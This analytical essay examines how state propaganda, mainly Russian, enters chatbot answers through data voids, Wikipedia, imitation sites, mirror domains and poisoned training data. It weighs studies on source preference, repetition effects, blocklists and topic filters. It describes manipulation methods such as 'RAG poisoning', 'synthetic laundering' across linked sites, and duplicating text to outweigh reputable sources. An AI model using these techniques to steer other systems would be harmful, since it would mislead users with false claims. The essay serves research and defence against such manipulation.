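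Chatbots can repeat a page from a site with no reputation when that page has no competition. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a reporter who spent 20 minutes writing an invented ranking of tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The reporter put it on a personal website, and leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching the web, since training takes far longer. The subject was a data void, so the search engine had no better page to return.

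### How models respond to familiar names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six companies. The researchers showed a model two news stories with the same meaning, attributed them to different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They controlled for the order of the stories. A model that judged only the content would have chosen each outlet about equally often.

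Several models strongly preferred some outlets to others. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly, perhaps because their training data included much of the same web text. The names of outlets influenced the models more than the names of scientific journals or online shops did.

The models' preferences depended on whether a source suited the topic, not only on its fame. They chose *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name was on a health paper, but only 19% when it was on a computer vision paper. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because they cover many subjects.

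Khan and colleagues also used real articles from AllSides, a site that presents left-wing, centrist and right-wing news coverage. The outlet influenced the models' choices more than the content did, and instructions to ignore the source mostly failed. This is the best evidence that a reputable name can help a story at the selection step. However, a question about journalistic standards invites a chatbot to judge the outlet, which is a different task from working out whether a missile killed a Danish pilot.

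*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) measured the effect of sources in real search results. All twelve models in its travel test marked down Facebook by 19 to 52 percentage points and Reddit by 24 to 51 points, and all of them favoured Booking.com by 6 to 21 points. In the shopping test, eleven models favoured Amazon, but a GPT model marked it down by 6 points. These preferences do not measure accuracy, since Booking.com makes money by selling rooms.

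A propagandist might imitate a trusted outlet's name instead of building a reputation. Khan and colleagues found that models usually treated an outlet's name and its web address alike if the two looked similar. When they looked different, the models' preference for the outlet could disappear. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it appeared under its full name, but only 53% when it appeared as @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this reliance on appearances. The Social Design Agency's imitation think tanks might therefore gain some of the benefit of a good reputation, provided that a search engine lists them.

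### Reputation against repetition

Search results often disagree, and a model then has to choose between them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied such conflicts by giving each of 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person. Everything in the tables was fictional, so the models could not know the answer from training.

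The researchers then attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users, and measured how much the labels changed the model's choice:

*source preference = chance of choosing an answer with sources named − chance without them*

Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to both kinds of individual, and government agencies ranked highest overall. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

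Repetition easily overcame this preference. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency's version against a version from social media, and presented the social media version in three ways:

| How the social media version appeared | Average change in preference | Version the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, from two accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two copies, both from the same account | 30.0 points | Social media |
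| One copy, with two accounts named above it | 6.2 points | Government |

A second copy from the same account adds no evidence, yet it had almost as much effect as a copy from another account. Naming two accounts above a single copy had much less effect. The models responded mainly to the repeated text rather than the number of people behind it.

The small model Gemma 3 4B favoured the government over social media by 3.4 points, but repetition shifted its preference by 33.2 points. Further training reduced the effect of repetition to 7.2 points without removing the preference for government sources. Asking models to assess credibility and ignore repetition also helped, but usually did not restore their original ranking.

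This gives mass publishing an advantage in retrieval that it often lacks in training, where deduplication removes copies. If a search returns one newspaper report and three copies of a Pravda article, the copies may outweigh the newspaper's better reputation. This depends on how well the search engine removes copies. The experiment also used multiple-choice questions, did not let the models reason step by step, and made both versions equally plausible. A model that reasons before answering might detect that the three pages contain the same article, and the false claim might contradict what the model learned in training.

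### State media and Wikipedia in chatbots' citations

FDD wrote 20 questions on each of three conflicts: Israel and Hamas, Russia and Ukraine, and China and Taiwan. In each set, six questions were about facts or breaking news, seven were about history and seven called for analysis. FDD also wrote two slanted versions of each question, for a total of about 180. It asked ChatGPT 5.0, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 these questions in October and November 2025, adding "Cite your sources" to each one.

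FDD's regional experts classified the cited outlets by hand. An outlet counted as state-aligned if it promoted a government's agenda and lacked editorial independence. This definition excluded the BBC but included Al Jazeera, which Qatar largely funds.

| Source | How often chatbots cited it |
|---|---|
| Any state-aligned outlet | 57% of responses |
| Wikipedia | 80% of questions (556 citations) |
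| Al Jazeera | 52% of questions (228 citations) |
| Anadolu Agency (Turkey) | 37% of questions on Israel and Hamas |
| China Daily | 20% of questions on China and Taiwan |
| Pravda or TASS | 20% of neutral questions on Russia and Ukraine |

FDD probably counted a question towards an outlet's percentage if any of the three chatbots cited that outlet. Three chatbots answering 180 questions should produce about 540 answers, and 52% of those would be 281, but the chatbots cited Al Jazeera only 228 times. If FDD did count this way, the rate for a single chatbot is lower than the percentage it reported. For example, if each chatbot independently cited Wikipedia on 42% of questions, at least one of them would cite it on about 80%.

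Search ranking alone might explain a rate like that. About one page in twenty in the search results that Tonneau and colleagues analysed came from Wikipedia. If each search returned ten results, up to half of searches would include a Wikipedia page, so a chatbot could cite Wikipedia on 42% of questions without preferring it to other sources. However, FDD's questions were different, and some, such as what the "One China" policy is, suit an encyclopedia.

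The 57% headline figure depends heavily on Al Jazeera. If the figures for Al Jazeera and for all state-aligned outlets have the same base, only 5% of cases involved a state-aligned outlet but not Al Jazeera. FDD counts Al Jazeera as state-aligned, and State Media Monitor also lists it as state-controlled. But readers told that propaganda appeared in most answers may think of RT or the Pravda network. Pravda and TASS appeared for about four of the 20 neutral Ukraine questions (20%).

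The chatbots reached these outlets directly, so the study shows that state media can get into answers without a trusted intermediary. FDD attributes Al Jazeera's success to its size, its wide reach and its free archive of more than a million articles. The chatbots cited Al Jazeera for 70% of neutral questions about Gaza and 65% of those slanted towards Israel, so slanting the questions made little difference.

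A chatbot can cite an outlet without repeating its view. When asked how much of Gaza was under Israeli military control, ChatGPT answered more than 50% and linked to articles with 70% and 81% in their headlines. Those figures covered no-go zones and areas under displacement orders, which is a broader category than military control. FDD treats the mismatch as a sign of unreliable citations, but ChatGPT's lower figure suggests that it did not simply copy its sources' numbers.

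FDD also tested whether chatbots could recognise state-aligned media. Given a list of the outlets cited in the study, Claude missed Iran's state-owned Press TV and added Cuba's Prensa Latina, which was not on the list. Even a model that generally prefers independent news can't discount a state outlet it doesn't recognise.

FDD considers Wikipedia's dominance a danger too, and points to groups of editors who have tried to slant articles on Israel and the Palestinians. But it doesn't report checking how many of the 556 citations led to slanted articles. In Tonneau and colleagues' sample, Wikipedia pages supported Kremlin narratives far less often than news pages did. If that is typical, a chatbot that cites Wikipedia instead of an average news page will usually be less exposed to Russian propaganda.

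### The Demos study and credible-looking sites

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics*, a narrower study by Miller, Perry and Devine. It examined how models handled material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the sanctioned organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. "GEO" stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of getting pages into chatbots' answers.

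According to Euronews, the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles. They wrote prompts about them in English, French and German for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. The study produced 3,000 answers, an average of four per model for each claim in each language.

| What the answer did | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the claim or presented it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% | 500 |
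| Addressed the subject without saying that the source was under sanctions | 30.9% | 930 |
| Rejected or debunked the claim in some way | 52% | 1,560 |

In one answer in the top row, GPT-4.1 Mini cited the foundation as evidence that Ukraine was sending processed human flesh to army warehouses and shops.

The middle row is harder to interpret because news outlets describe it differently. InternetUA says these answers used the foundation's narratives without naming their origin, while Euronews says they addressed the topic without mentioning the sanctioned source. By Euronews's description, an answer about Ukraine's power cuts could fall into this group without repeating anything false. Only the 16.6% is clear evidence that propaganda influenced an answer, and even that figure combines answers that endorsed a claim with answers that treated it as debatable.

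The researchers call the foundation's method "RAG poisoning", which means planting false material where chatbots will find it. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is answering with the help of retrieved pages. InternetUA adds that the material goes on sites that look credible. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, reports that the models cited the foundation's content through 437 different links on a network of sites that reinforced one another. He calls this "synthetic laundering" because it makes one source look like many.

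This description fits allied or imitation sites better than it fits Wikipedia or an established newspaper. The foundation poses as a human rights group, and one of the report's authors told Euronews that AI had mistaken it for a real one. The study therefore supports the idea that looking authoritative helps propaganda, but it is weak evidence that genuinely reputable sites pass it on. Multiple links may also help because, as Schuster and colleagues found, a model can treat copies of a claim as support for it.

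Miller also reports that 98% of the pages the researchers audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and he presents this as a sign that the operators had prepared the pages for machines. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post, replies that a standard WordPress plugin applies this setting automatically. It also reports the same setting on Demos's own page about the report and on the Euronews article. The objection is strong, because a setting that ordinary publishers also use is weak evidence of the operators' intentions. The setting may still make the pages easier to retrieve.

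The blog post's other main objection is that the models could have remembered the claims from training. This is plausible for answers without a citation but less convincing for answers that link to the foundation's pages, particularly those that describe what a page contains. The researchers could have separated memory from retrieval by asking the same questions with web search switched off.

Two of the companies questioned whether the study reflected what the public uses. OpenAI told Euronews that it had retired the tested model, which had been available only to developers. Mistral said that the researchers had tested a raw model rather than its finished assistant.

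More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. In October 2026, GDI reported that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. GDI deliberately chose topics with data voids, so the figure is weak evidence of how the models answer ordinary questions.

The Council on Foreign Relations article *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a case from the 2026 US midterm elections. A fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. The article argues that a chatbot gives such a story more credibility than any social media post could, which would mean that the chatbot itself can act as the trusted intermediary.

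### Answers that cited an intermediary

The argument for trusted intermediaries would be strongest if chatbots often cited respected sites that had repeated propaganda. Researchers and reporters have traced several answers to sites that passed on material from elsewhere:

| Chatbot | Site it cited | Where the site's material came from |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | American Military News | An influencer who writes for RT |
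| Copilot, in Swedish | Romanian Newsweek | Unconfirmed reports and anonymous X accounts |
| ChatGPT, in Italian, Spanish and German | azerbaycan.com | An RT article |
| DeepSeek | VT Foreign Policy | A site known to spread material from Russian influence operations |

The two Copilot cases, on the Trump effigy and the Danish pilot, come closest to what the argument predicts, because both involved news sites.

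The other two come from the study by Maristany de las Casas. ChatGPT cited the azerbaycan.com page when he asked for a list of Ukrainian war crimes. The page was in English and its publisher was little known in the countries where those languages are spoken, so reputation probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT used it. But the repost hid the article's origin, and a filter that blocked RT's own address would have missed it. ChatGPT also listed the page next to verified sources, which made it look more authoritative.

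VT Foreign Policy, formerly Veterans Today, is a poor example of a trusted site. It has spread stories from Storm-1516 and the Foundation to Battle Injustice, and is connected to outlets that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. Grok used another kind of intermediary when it quoted posts on X by RT journalists and by influencers who often share RT's content. Maristany de las Casas did not count the influencers as state-attributed sources, so his 18% figure leaves out some material that reached answers through them.

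These cases are stronger evidence that intermediaries hide where propaganda comes from than that they give it extra weight, because an obscure site can hide an article's origin as well as a famous one can.

None of the four cases involved Wikipedia, but the usual methods would probably miss a case that did. FDD and Maristany de las Casas classified citations by the site or account they led to, so a link to a Wikipedia article that relies on TASS would not count as state media in either study. To find such cases, researchers would have to open each cited article, identify the sentence the chatbot used and read its footnote. They would also need to check earlier versions of the article, since an editor might have added the sentence after the chatbot answered.

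### An experiment with disputed territories

Li and colleagues tested what happens when a model can retrieve only state media, using their WorldStateMedia collection and 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. The model had to choose which of the claimant countries a territory, such as Crimea, belonged to. The researchers asked about each territory in several languages and counted an English answer as correct if it agreed with Wikipedia.

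They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received state media articles either in English, which mostly address foreigners, or in other languages, which mostly address people at home. The articles came either from the country associated with the question's language or from a pool covering all the claimants. They compared the answers from these 16 combinations with the models' answers without retrieval. For Wikipedia there were eight combinations.

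| Pages retrieved | Agreement with Wikipedia rose | Little change | Agreement fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| State media | 2 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The Wikipedia result is partly circular, because Wikipedia also supplied the answers counted as correct. It shows that models can use the pages they retrieve, but not that Wikipedia is more accurate than other sources on disputed borders. The state media result also measures distance from Wikipedia, but it is more informative because it shows that state media changed the models' answers in half the combinations.

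The source of the articles also affected how much a model's answers varied by language. The researchers compared how often answers agreed with Wikipedia when questions were asked in the controlling country's language and when they were asked in the other claimants' languages. When models used only English articles from the country associated with the question's language, the gap exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R. English-language state media caused more divergence than media in the countries' own languages. Li and colleagues suggest that the English articles may be more polarising, or that models may adopt biased views more readily in English.

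Pooling articles from all the claimants made every model's answers more consistent across languages. But it also produced the answers that agreed least with Wikipedia, so balancing rival governments' claims did not substitute for using an independent source.

The experiment did not test whether a reputable site has an advantage. Li and colleagues retrieved articles by how closely their text resembled the question, which ignores links and reputation. They also never gave a model Wikipedia and state media together, so it did not have to choose between them. All four models date from 2024, and the researchers leave testing newer ones to future work.

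The results are most relevant to languages in which one government's media supply much of the news. Li and colleagues designed the single-country searches to approximate that situation. A chatbot searching in Belarusian or Uyghur may find few pages on a territorial dispute from other outlets, whichever sources it prefers.

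## Whether each route can be blocked

Developers can blocklist the Pravda network's addresses to keep its pages out of a chatbot's search results. They are unlikely to block Wikipedia or a national newspaper, because that would remove far more good material than bad. By this reasoning, a false claim does more lasting damage on a trusted site than on a propaganda site, even if it appears there less often. This assumes that developers use blocklists, and that blocking a site keeps its claims out of answers as well as its links.

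Developers do not always block even the outlets that governments have sanctioned. The EU banned RT and Sputnik in March 2022. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from these and other sanctioned Russian outlets. Three gave full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after finding web pages that said the outlets were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) names the three chatbots. The test shows that chatbots can still reach these outlets, but it does not measure how often they do so unprompted, because the group asked for the outlets by name.

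### Questions built from data voids

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested a much longer list in October 2026, as part of its study of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. It wrote questions from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets have hardly covered, such as "Did Russia take control of Volnoye in Ukraine?" In one run, Mistral answered yes, citing the Russian defence ministry without a caveat. Claude also quoted the ministry's statement, but warned that every report it had found came from Sputnik or TASS and that it could find no independent confirmation.

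Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%. The percentages that GDI gives for how the models treated those claims imply roughly these numbers:

| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 38 | 37 |
| Repeated it, but flagged or contradicted it | 54 | 18 |
| Repeated it without judging it | 11 | 29 |
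| Presented it as true | 25 | 44 |

The 70% figure makes the models, especially Claude, look worse than they were. It includes answers like Claude's on Volnoye, which is about as good as an answer can be when no independent source has reported on the village. The last row is more worrying because it shows that Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%.

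Even those rates apply only to topics that GDI chose because they lacked coverage. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

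GDI saw Claude read TASS, RT and Sputnik, but never saw Mistral read them. Mistral still repeated the claims as often as Claude did, so it must have got them from less famous sites or from its training.

### The exclusion list

GDI expected that a regularly updated list of sites tied to hostile states might solve the problem. It gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 answers with matching answers produced without the list. With the list, the number of answers whose search results included listed sites fell from 30 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim rose from 10 to 13.

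An audit that counted only links to propaganda sites would have shown almost complete success, but the list made no detectable difference to what the answers said. The sample is too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the change in the rate of agreement runs from a fall of about 14 percentage points to a rise of about 31, so the list could have nearly halved the rate or doubled it.

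Chance could easily account for three extra answers. When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, the replies ranged from "no evidence" to a flat statement that Russia had taken the village. But chance is a poor explanation for why 13 of Claude's 34 answers still agreed with the claims after the listed sites were removed. If those sites had been the only source of Claude's agreement, removing them should have eliminated nearly all of it.

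The most likely reason is that other sites carried the same claims. Removing 191 sites does not fill the data void, so the next page in the search results may be a copy of one that was removed.

Claude's training data may also have included some of the claims. This is plausible for stories that Russian outlets have repeated for years, but not for the Volnoye claim, since the ministry's statement dates from July 2026.

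The wording of the questions may also keep agreement high, with or without a list. A yes-or-no question about a named village states the claim before the model has read anything, and a model that then finds no contradiction may say yes.

How much a blocklist has to remove depends on the language of the question. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* put the same questions to chatbots in several languages in September 2026. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results saved with 14 of 98 answers in Russian and with none of the 98 matching answers in English. Policy Genome cautions that this does not prove a model used the pages. Still, a developer who tested a blocklist only in English could underestimate its effect for people who ask in Russian.

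A blocklist could make some answers worse. Claude warned about Volnoye because it saw that all the reports came from Sputnik and TASS. If a blocklist had hidden those two but left a copy on an unlisted site, the copy would have looked like an independent report. This could explain the three extra answers that agreed with the claims, but chance would explain them equally well.

### Copies that a domain list misses

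Russian outlets have spent years getting around lists of blocked web addresses. The German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can* describes how RT and Sputnik use mirror sites, which are identical copies of their websites on domains that the EU has not blocked. RT's German service also has mirror channels on Telegram.

Other publishers also copy Russian state media. Channel 24, a Ukrainian news outlet, reports that Insightnews Media tracked dozens of Kremlin-aligned outlets in ten EU countries and found more than 500 instances of material taken directly from Russian state media. These sites often reprint the text word for word, but they operate legally, so a blocklist based on EU sanctions would leave them out.

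Few of these sites are trusted intermediaries. A mirror has no reputation of its own, so a developer could block it without losing anything, but would have to find it first. Most copies of state text may sit on sites like this, as in the Chinese training data, where only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government and news domains. The argument about blocking therefore compares the wrong pair of sites, because an obscure site that nobody has listed is harder to deal with than either RT, which is already on the lists, or Wikipedia, where volunteers can see and change the text.

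### TildeOpen's two filters

The Latvian company Tilde faced the same problem with training data. *TildeOpen LLM* describes how its developers prepared text in 34 European languages for a 30-billion-parameter model. They built most of the collection from ready-made web datasets, checked the 300 most frequent domains in each language, and removed sites that appeared on public blacklists or their own. The lists covered outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network, and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. The developers treat this step as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

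Afterwards they still found Russian text with strong anti-Western sentiment and anti-Ukrainian propaganda. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds topics from words that tend to occur together. They deleted every group whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

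They justify such a blunt method by arguing that Russian law suppresses one side of these debates. Public opposition to the war can bring up to 15 years in prison, so text from Russia on the subject is one-sided whoever publishes it. A list of propaganda sites can't correct for that, because the missing opinions were never published.

A topic filter can remove text that a domain list can't, including text on trusted sites. If the web datasets included Russian Wikipedia's articles on the war, the filter probably deleted them and their Pravda links. It would also have deleted everything else on the subject, including accurate reporting by Russian journalists in exile. The developers worry about losing social and cultural nuance from sources such as forums.

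The developers applied the topic filter only to Russian. A translated TASS story on an unlisted Serbian or Bulgarian site had to pass the domain list and the general quality rules, but no topic filter. The developers also removed listed domains before they removed duplicates. Once the original RT article is gone, a mirror of it no longer counts as a duplicate and can stay in the data. Developers could close this gap by keeping the deleted articles as a reference and removing close matches wherever they appear, much as Waight and colleagues searched for Chinese state text. They would need to keep fact-checks that quote the original at length.

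Nobody has shown how well the filtering worked. The developers carried out no formal safety or bias evaluation, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. A useful test would be to train two small models, one on the filtered Russian text and one on the same text unfiltered, and ask both about the war.

### How corrections reach a model

A correction has to pass through several systems before it changes a chatbot's answers, and each system keeps old text in a different way.

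| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to Wikipedia | The live article, within minutes | Older snapshots, copies on other sites, trained models |
| New web crawl | The newest saved version of a page | Earlier captures and the datasets made from them |
| Search index update | What chatbots find from then on | Copies elsewhere, and whatever the model has learned |
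| Blocklist for search | Access to the listed sites | Unlisted copies, and whatever the model has learned |
| Training on corrections | Answers about the corrected subject | Falsehoods that nobody has identified |
| Full retraining | Everything the model knows | Any propaganda still in the training data |

How quickly Wikipedia removes propaganda depends on when somebody notices it. A plausible sentence with a footnote can last for years, though obvious vandalism may be gone in minutes. On Russian Wikipedia, one of the bursts of Pravda links that DFRLab and CheckFirst identified dates from October 2022, more than two years before their audit.

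Once editors fix an article, the correction can reach the next model fairly easily, because a developer can download a fresh copy of the whole encyclopedia. Developers do not always do this; Olmo 3, for example, used an outdated copy.

Corrections on the open web reach training data less reliably. A new crawl adds another version of a page without erasing the old one, and a dataset that combines several crawls may contain both. Reusing existing datasets adds further delay. TildeOpen's developers did no crawling themselves, and one of their sources, MADLAD-400, dates from 2023. If a newspaper corrected an article in 2024, any copy in that dataset is still uncorrected. Operators of propaganda sites don't want to correct anything, so the only remedy is to leave their pages out.

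In search, the delay can be much shorter, but the search still has to return the correction for the user's question. Copilot was still repeating the story of the dead F-16 instructor about three months after Denmark's defence minister denied it. A blocklist takes effect as soon as the developer switches it on, which is its main advantage over waiting for search results to improve.

Once a model has learned a claim, removing it takes the full retraining that DFRLab describes, whether the text came from Wikipedia or from a Pravda site. Developers may be able to correct the model's answers about a known falsehood with less computation, since further training on true statements restored the right capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments. A chatbot that searches the web may also find a refutation, even if its weights still favour the false version. Neither remedy helps with a falsehood that nobody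 has spotted, and falsehoods may be harder to spot in an encyclopedia than on a site known for propaganda. This is the best remaining reason to think that intermediaries do more lasting damage, though no study has measured how long claims from each route persist.

### The price of distrusting intermediaries

Developers could try to close the second route by blocking trusted sites or discounting what they publish. Tonneau and colleagues' search results give a rough idea of how much other material blocking would remove. Blocking all the news and government sites in them would remove about four other pages for every page that supported a Kremlin narrative. For Wikipedia, the ratio is about 32 to one, although that is based on only about three supportive pages. Chatbots also rely on Wikipedia partly because many newspapers block them, so without it they would draw more of their answers from the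 state outlets that stay open.

The losses would include corrections, such as the articles that refuted the F-16 story. NewsGuard has described a product that removes the Pravda network's articles about a false claim, which average 18,000 per claim by the company's count, and gives the model a written refutation instead. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Steven Brill, says models could then debunk the claim as well as avoid repeating it. The company is describing its own product, but the reasoning fits GDI's result, in which blocking alone left the model with nothing to contradict the claim.

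Developers can also check individual Wikipedia articles without excluding the whole site. Before each training run, a developer could repeat CheckFirst's search for articles that cite Pravda sites, and review or drop the roughly 133 in English. This would miss claims that editors had copied without a link, or with a link to a site the search didn't cover. But it weakens the argument that Wikipedia is too reputable to block, since a blocklist can contain individual articles as well as domains.

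How a model handles a doubtful claim may matter more than which sites it can open. GDI does not object to chatbots reading state media, or even sanctioned sites, as long as they name the source and put the claim in context. Claude and Mistral repeated claims equally often, but Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of those it repeated, while Mistral did so for only 20%. At Claude's rate, Mistral would have presented claims as true in about 25 answers instead of 44, with no change to the sites it could read.
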